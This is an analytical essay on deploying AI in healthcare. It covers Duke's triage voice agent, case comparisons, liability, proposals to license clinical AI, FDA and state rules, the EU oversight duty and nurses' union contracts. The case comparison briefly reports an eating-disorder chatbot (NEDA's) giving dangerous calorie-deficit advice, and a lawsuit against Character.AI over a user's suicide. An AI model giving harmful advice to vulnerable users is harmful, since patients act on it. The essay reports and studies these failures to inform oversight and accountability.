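The AI Now Institute openly criticises the AI industry and describes its health research as "action-oriented". Wells and Park argue that AI in nursing shifts power towards companies, and they dispute that the United States is short of nurses. Focus groups like theirs are a good way to learn what kinds of trouble a tool can cause, including trouble that its maker never thought to measure, but they cannot show how often it happens. Nurses who are content with their software may also be less inclined to take part. Susan's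 day makes it even harder to judge how common these problems are, because she is a composite character and no single nurse need have had a day like hers.

Wells and Park write that nurses often have to work with untested tools, and that nobody has told them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. A service that cuts its technicians or reviewers can therefore still claim that a human is in charge, even though that person has more to check and doesn't know that checking is now their job.

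Wells and Park also call AI a marketing term more than a coherent set of technologies. Whatever one thinks of their politics, this matters in the Bronx because the nurses' protection depends on what counts as AI. A contract that applied whenever a hospital replaced staff with any software or outside contractor would avoid disputes over the definition.

### Duke's telephone agent

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina has automated part of its nurses' work but kept the nurses. Patients can call a triage line if they feel ill during treatment, but many callers want to change an appointment or ask about a form. Sage, an AI voice agent made by Ellipsis Health, now answers first. It asks what the caller needs, collects information and screens out non-clinical requests.

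In a pilot of an AI voice agent, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26%, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*. Duke is extending the agent to all eight of its sites, Jill Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. The projected saving is 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year, the work of three or four full-time people.

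This is augmentation, and it looks like a sensible use of software. A nurse who spends less time on appointments has more time for a patient who is vomiting after chemotherapy, and the shorter queue should help that patient reach her. Duke could later use the time saved to employ fewer nurses. Those hours would then no longer be available for the sickest callers, which would weaken the main argument for the agent's safety.

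The remaining danger is in the calls that no longer go straight to a nurse, about 490 more in every 1,000 than before. Yesil, a doctor, gives the example of a slight fever, which can be the only sign of a life-threatening infection in someone having chemotherapy. A patient might mention it in passing while asking to move an appointment. If 1% of those 490 callers had a symptom like that, the agent would have to recognise about five of them in every 1,000 calls. A nurse might have missed some of them too, but she could have heard that a caller was short of breath.

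The pilot's figures concern time, and Yesil rightly says that fewer calls do not prove that decisions are safer. No published account of the pilot documents a patient harmed by the agent or shows how many urgent symptoms it missed. Duke is well placed to find out because it still employs nurses who can judge the calls. Each week, they could listen to a random sample of those the agent did not pass to them. They could also trace patients who went to an emergency department soon after calling and check how the agent handled their calls.

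### The cases compared

| | NEDA | Arkansas | Montefiore | Mercy Health | Duke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the task | A fixed script, until the vendor added generative AI | A fixed formula with no room for exceptions | Paperwork only, according to the hospital | Sending monitor data and alerts to bedside staff | Taking details and directing calls |
| Competence test | A trial of an earlier version | Errors remained until the lawsuits | None reported | None reported | A pilot, with results on calls and time |
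| Case review | Outside users found the fault | Lawyers and experts found the errors | Unclear since the nurses left | The technicians' watch is ending | Nurses remain who could do it |
| Escalation | Referral to the 988 line | Appeals and lawsuits | Unclear who now contests refusals | Alerts go straight to the nurse | The agent passes calls to triage nurses |
| Who answers for the care | NEDA, which blamed a change by its vendor | The state, in court | The hospital, which relies on a contractor | The hospital | The institute |
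| Documented harm to patients | Dangerous advice, no known injury | Missed meals, treatment and personal care | None | None | None |

The losses are clearest in case review. At NEDA and in Arkansas, people outside the service ended up doing it, and they succeeded because they had unusual advantages. Maxwell knew from experience what bad advice looked like and could publish a screenshot. The people in Arkansas knew how many hours of help they had lost, and some of them found a lawyer. A patient at Montefiore would have more difficulty, because if an insurer refuses to pay for her operation, she has no way to know that a nurse would have found the test result needed to reverse the decision.

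Most of these services formally kept a way to escalate cases to staff, but it depended on staff having the time and authority to handle them. Arkansas kept its nurses but removed their authority. Mercy Health's nurses will keep their authority but may have less time to use it. Duke's nurses seem to have kept both time and authority, which is a better reason for confidence in Duke's service than anything known about its software.

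Competence tests were weak at almost all of these services. Only NEDA's chatbot had been through a randomised trial, and its vendor later changed it. The tested version could not have recommended a calorie deficit, because nobody had written that advice into it. The trial is therefore a poor defence of what happened, though this does not mean such trials are useless.

These cases are a poor guide to how often automation goes wrong, because all but Duke's became public through controversy. NEDA's staff had a union and a recording of the call, Montefiore's nurses had just been on a famous strike, and the people in Arkansas had determined lawyers. A clinic that replaced its receptionists with software and had no trouble would not be in the news, and neither would one whose patients quietly stopped calling. Duke's case is biased the other way, since hospitals like to announce pilots that saved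 time.

Better evidence would have to come from services that had no reason to expect attention. A health ministry or an insurer could ask every hospital that replaces clinical staff with software to report the same few figures, such as emergency admissions, missed diagnoses and complaints, for the year before and the year after. The data would then include hospitals where nothing went wrong.

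## Who answers for an AI's care

The people in Arkansas who lost hours of home care at least knew whom to sue, because the state had set their hours. Responsibility for an AI's care is often harder to trace. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it is unclear in the United States who should set the rules for medical AI, who should validate it and who should pay when it harms someone.

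### Responsibility when people delegate

Suppose the client in the invented clinic had attempted suicide after the lay counsellor missed her first hint. In England and most of the United States, the client could sue the clinic, because an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It means that the client does not have to work out whether the fault lay in the counsellor's training, workload or judgement, and that the defendant is usually insured.

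The supervising psychologist would generally be liable only for his own negligence, such as hearing the recording in time to act but doing nothing, or giving the counsellor clients he knew she couldn't handle. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, takes a similar approach to discipline. It holds a doctor accountable for the decision to delegate and for the patient's overall care, but not for mistakes made by the person who takes on the work.

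A nurse who makes a serious mistake can also lose her licence, which prevents her from working as a nurse for another employer. A lay counsellor has no licence, so if the clinic dismisses her, she may start similar work elsewhere the following week. Her patients therefore depend more on her supervisor and employer.

Patients can also complain, first to the clinic and then to a licensing body or an ombudsman. A complaint costs little and can lead to retraining or new rules without anyone having to prove negligence in court.

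### What changes when software gives the care

Nobody can sue a chatbot or strike it off a register. Vicarious liability normally depends on a negligent employee, and software isn't an employee. If a chatbot had missed the client's hint, she would probably have to show that the clinic was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring it, or that the product was defective. Either claim needs technical experts and the company's records.

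Claims against makers are also uncertain in the United States, where courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide, but the parties settled before the court decided whether the company was liable. A maker of medical software may also argue that it warned the doctor, who was responsible for protecting the patient. American courts have long accepted this defence from drug companies. It should be much weaker when a patient uses the product without a doctor.

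A new EU product liability directive makes such claims easier for software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not show that the maker was careless. If the technical evidence is too difficult to obtain or explain, a court may presume the defect.

The clinician who signs is the easiest person to find. In the example of 1,000 AI decisions a day, each reviewed for one minute, 30 wrong decisions reached patients. Three clinicians could do the reviewing, so each would sign about ten wrong decisions a day. Each could be held liable for errors she had little chance of catching, while the clinic that set the pace might escape notice.

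| | The AI's maker | The clinic that uses it | The clinician who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence that an authority can withdraw | No practitioner's licence; a regulator can act against a medical device | The clinic's own, where it needs one | Hers |
| Liability for supervision | Depends on its contract and its role in monitoring | For careless selection, set-up or monitoring | For careless review |
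| Employer's liability | For its own staff | For the clinician, but probably not for the software | None |
| Complaints route | The company, and a regulator if the product is a device | The clinic's usual procedure | Her licensing board |

A company can voluntarily accept more responsibility. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance covering its prescribing AI. Insurance makes compensation more likely, but a policy has limits and exclusions, and the patient may still have to prove fault.

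### Licensing an AI like a clinician

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) proposes giving clinical AI a licence modelled on those of doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises their argument that device rules suit generative AI poorly because its makers update it often, nobody can list all its uses in advance, and several companies may have built parts of it.

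Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the proposed licence. The AI would first have to pass technical tests for each skill, then work under supervision in an accredited health centre, much like a doctor in residency. The licence would define what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital could set tighter limits. The developer would run updated tests every year and report how the AI performs in practice. A board would hear complaints and could order changes, put the AI on probation or withdraw its licence. A public database would list the AI systems the board had disciplined.

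Liability would depend on how much autonomy the AI had. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable when the AI had a restricted licence or performed higher-risk functions. The developer would become liable as the AI gained autonomy, for example in lower-risk functions.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel developed the idea of licensing AI in *JAMA* in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gave the example of an AI providing primary care in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. After a supervised period in the clinic, it might get a licence to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would issue the licence for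 a year or two, and states would have to recognise it.

The exam would exclude few products. GPT-4 comfortably passed practice versions of the licensing exam in 2023, and Bean and colleagues' British experiment showed that such knowledge may do little to help a real user. The supervised period is therefore the more important test. The proposal's value depends on how many cases clinicians review and how serious an error must be to end the trial.

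Making developers liable only when their product works alone also lets them avoid liability by keeping a clinician nominally in charge. A doctor who approves a decision every minute would then be protecting the company more than the patient. It would be better to assign liability to whoever could have prevented the error. The developer should be liable for a fault in the model even if a doctor approved the decision, and the clinic should be liable if it gave the doctor only a minute to find the fault.

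Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call the original proposal "a clever thought experiment" and like its flexibility, but they raise several difficulties. Someone would still have to assess each model's dangers before release, so some central regulation would probably remain. They also say it is unsettled who would take responsibility for the AI's decisions and errors. Medical boards know how to judge doctors, but it is unclear whether a comparable body could develop the expertise to judge AI.

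A suspended doctor's patients can often see another doctor, but suspending an AI's licence could close the service on the same day in every clinic that relies on it. The rural clinic in Bergman's example has few or no doctors to take over. A board that knows this may be slow to act. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a think tank's model bill for American states, would require plans for continuing patients' care if a service shuts down, and any licensing scheme needs a similar requirement.

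The bill favours companies more than the academic proposals do. It would grant them a two-year provisional licence and partly shield them from liability during that period. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* explains that the shield would limit damages for non-economic harm, such as pain and suffering, if the company complied with the rules. The aim is to attract companies to the market. But the shield would apply when there is least evidence about the product, and patients harmed by its undiscovered faults would bear part of the loss themselves.

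### The case for independent practice

Some argue that a well-tested AI should be allowed to treat patients without a clinician, for two reasons. Nurse practitioners gained independence after trials found that their patients did as well as doctors' patients. And because clinicians are scarce, the alternative to an AI is often no care.

A Cochrane review by Laurant and colleagues (2018) covered 18 randomised trials in which nurses took over work from primary care doctors. Patients treated by nurses probably had similar or slightly better health and were probably slightly more satisfied. In a trial of 1,316 patients in New York (Mundinger and colleagues, 2000), nurse practitioners had the same authority as the doctors, and the two groups of patients had similar health after six months.

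But the nurses in these trials did not always work alone. In a British trial of same-day appointments (Shum and colleagues, 2000), nurses managed 73% of their patients without a doctor's input and had a doctor's help with the rest. The history is also less simple than the argument suggests, because some American states had given nurse practitioners independence before the New York trial, partly to get care to rural areas.

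The first premise does support a fair rule that a provider who matches doctors in trials should be able to gain independence without being a doctor. AI hasn't yet met that standard for general care. People supervised the software in the trials of AMIE and Therabot, and neither trial compared the health of patients treated by AI alone with that of patients treated by clinicians. Nurses could also examine patients, and they kept their licences and professional duties after they became independent. Independence meant that no doctor had to approve a nurse's decisions, but the nurse still answered for them.

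The second premise is true in many places, particularly for mental health care in poorer countries. Bergman argues that using AI to help existing clinicians cannot close a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, because the number of clinicians still limits how many patients get care. He regards autonomous AI as the only way to expand capacity, but he overlooks the supervised lay workers who expanded it in Goa and Harare. Training and supervising these workers also takes time and money.

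Many people recover without professional care, however. Whiteford and colleagues (2013) estimated that 23% of people with untreated major depression recover within three months and 53% within a year. An AI therapist has to improve on those figures. In the British experiment with written scenarios, people who used a search engine or any other method they chose were more likely than chatbot users to name a relevant condition, and judged the urgency about as well.

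Others turn to someone unqualified. Das and colleagues (2012) sent actors posing as patients to health providers in India. In their rural sample, 67% of providers reported having no medical qualifications, correct diagnoses were rare, and wrong treatments were common. A good AI could well be safer than these providers. Its advocates are right that comparing it only with a careful doctor ignores the care many people actually get.

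The comparison also has to include people who would have seen a clinician but use the AI because it is cheaper or quicker. Let A be the share of patients who recover with the AI alone, N the share who recover with no professional care, C the share who recover with a clinician, and d the share of the AI's users who would otherwise have had a clinician. If C is higher than A, the AI improves recovery overall only if

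d < (A − N) / (C − N)

Suppose 40% of patients recover without care, 50% with the AI and 65% with a clinician. Compared with no care, the AI adds 10 percentage points and a clinician adds 25, so the service does good overall only if fewer than 10/25, or 40%, of its users would otherwise have seen a clinician. If 60% would have, it does harm, even though the AI is better than no care.

In Bergman's rural clinic, d could be close to zero, while at a city hospital that buys software to replace staff, it could be close to one. The shortage argument therefore supports independent AI only in particular places, so a company can't use it to justify selling the same product everywhere. Regulators could ask new users where they would otherwise have gone for care, and check later whether local clinics had cut staff.

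The conclusion also depends on somebody answering for the care, a premise the argument leaves out. Where care is scarce, an AI that has matched clinicians at a defined task in a trial without live supervision should be allowed to do that task alone, if its maker is liable and a person can take the cases it passes on. Requiring a doctor to sign off on every decision would then mostly limit how many people the AI could treat. The evidence doesn't yet justify letting AI provide general medical or psychiatric care on its own.

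### American law in late 2026

No federal law gives AI a general right to practise medicine. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would let an AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, but only if a state authorised it by statute and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* lists it as still in committee. The bill does not settle who would be liable for a bad prescription.

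The FDA regulates software when its intended use makes it a medical device, but the agency has not settled its position on AI that advises patients directly. Its January 2026 guidance on decision-support software covered only tools for professionals, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out. In August, the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

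The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices would rate risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. By this measure, an AI that prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would be less risky than one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that software for patients might count as riskier than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Adding "talk to your doctor" to firm advice would not make it count as information. Software that sent everyone to the emergency department would count as failing.

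The FDA also cites the framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, and is considering tests modelled on the way clinicians qualify. Developers would test the finished product, not just the underlying model. The agency has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours this exchange. Closer monitoring would reveal faults that no trial could, but the first patients would encounter them, so the exchange suits low-risk products best.

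Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The paper also leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices, so a company with a health chatbot can't tell from it whether the FDA's rules will apply. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the agency received more than 500 comments, and their advice differed widely.

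*States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that states are moving faster, and in opposite directions. Utah is letting companies phase out doctors' review, over its medical board's objections. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with conditions, for tasks such as analysing session notes, but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

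A company that sold Therabot as therapy in Illinois would probably break this law, even if its staff read every message. The law does little for people who confide in a general chatbot not marketed as therapy, and it exempts self-help materials. The law gives patients someone to hold responsible for formal therapy, but it blocks a tested and supervised chatbot that might help people who can't find a therapist.

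The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state lawmakers, favours the opposite approach. Its *Clinical AI Services Act* would make autonomous AI a new class of healthcare provider and treat its work as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". Bressman and Bergman both prefer national standards, partly to avoid conflicting state rules. AI health companies are also lobbying for a national licence, according to GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*.

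### Europe's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI, which includes AI in many medical devices, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. A hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Arkansas nurses had no authority over the formula's result, so they would not have met that standard.

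Oversight has to suit the system's risk and autonomy, but the duty does not require a doctor to approve every decision. Europe already allows some medical AI to work alone. ChestLink, made by Oxipit, has been certified in Europe since 2022 to report on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist.

The oversight requirement was due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone it until August 2028. Meanwhile, hospitals and manufacturers still have to follow Europe's medical device rules, and new product liability rules will give patients a way to claim compensation before the oversight requirement takes effect.

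### The contract at Allegheny General

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh have used a labour contract to set limits on AI that federal law does not. The three-year agreement, ratified on 26 October 2026, includes the hospital's first provisions on AI. Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*, reports that the provisions are meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement. The union represents about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners at the hospital, and 99% of those voting had authorised a strike less than two weeks before the agreement was ratified.

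Those are sensible things to protect, because a staffing ratio keeps someone available when software raises an alarm, and protection for clinical judgement could let a nurse overrule the software without risking her job. The clause's effect will depend on what the hospital has to do when it wants to cut posts or when a nurse disagrees with the software, and the equivalent clause at Montefiore requires only a meeting.

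A union contract is also a limited safeguard for patients. If the hospital breaks it, the nurses can file a grievance, but a patient generally can't. The contract doesn't cover chatbots that patients use at home. The Allegheny agreement expires in October 2029, when the nurses will have to negotiate its protections again.
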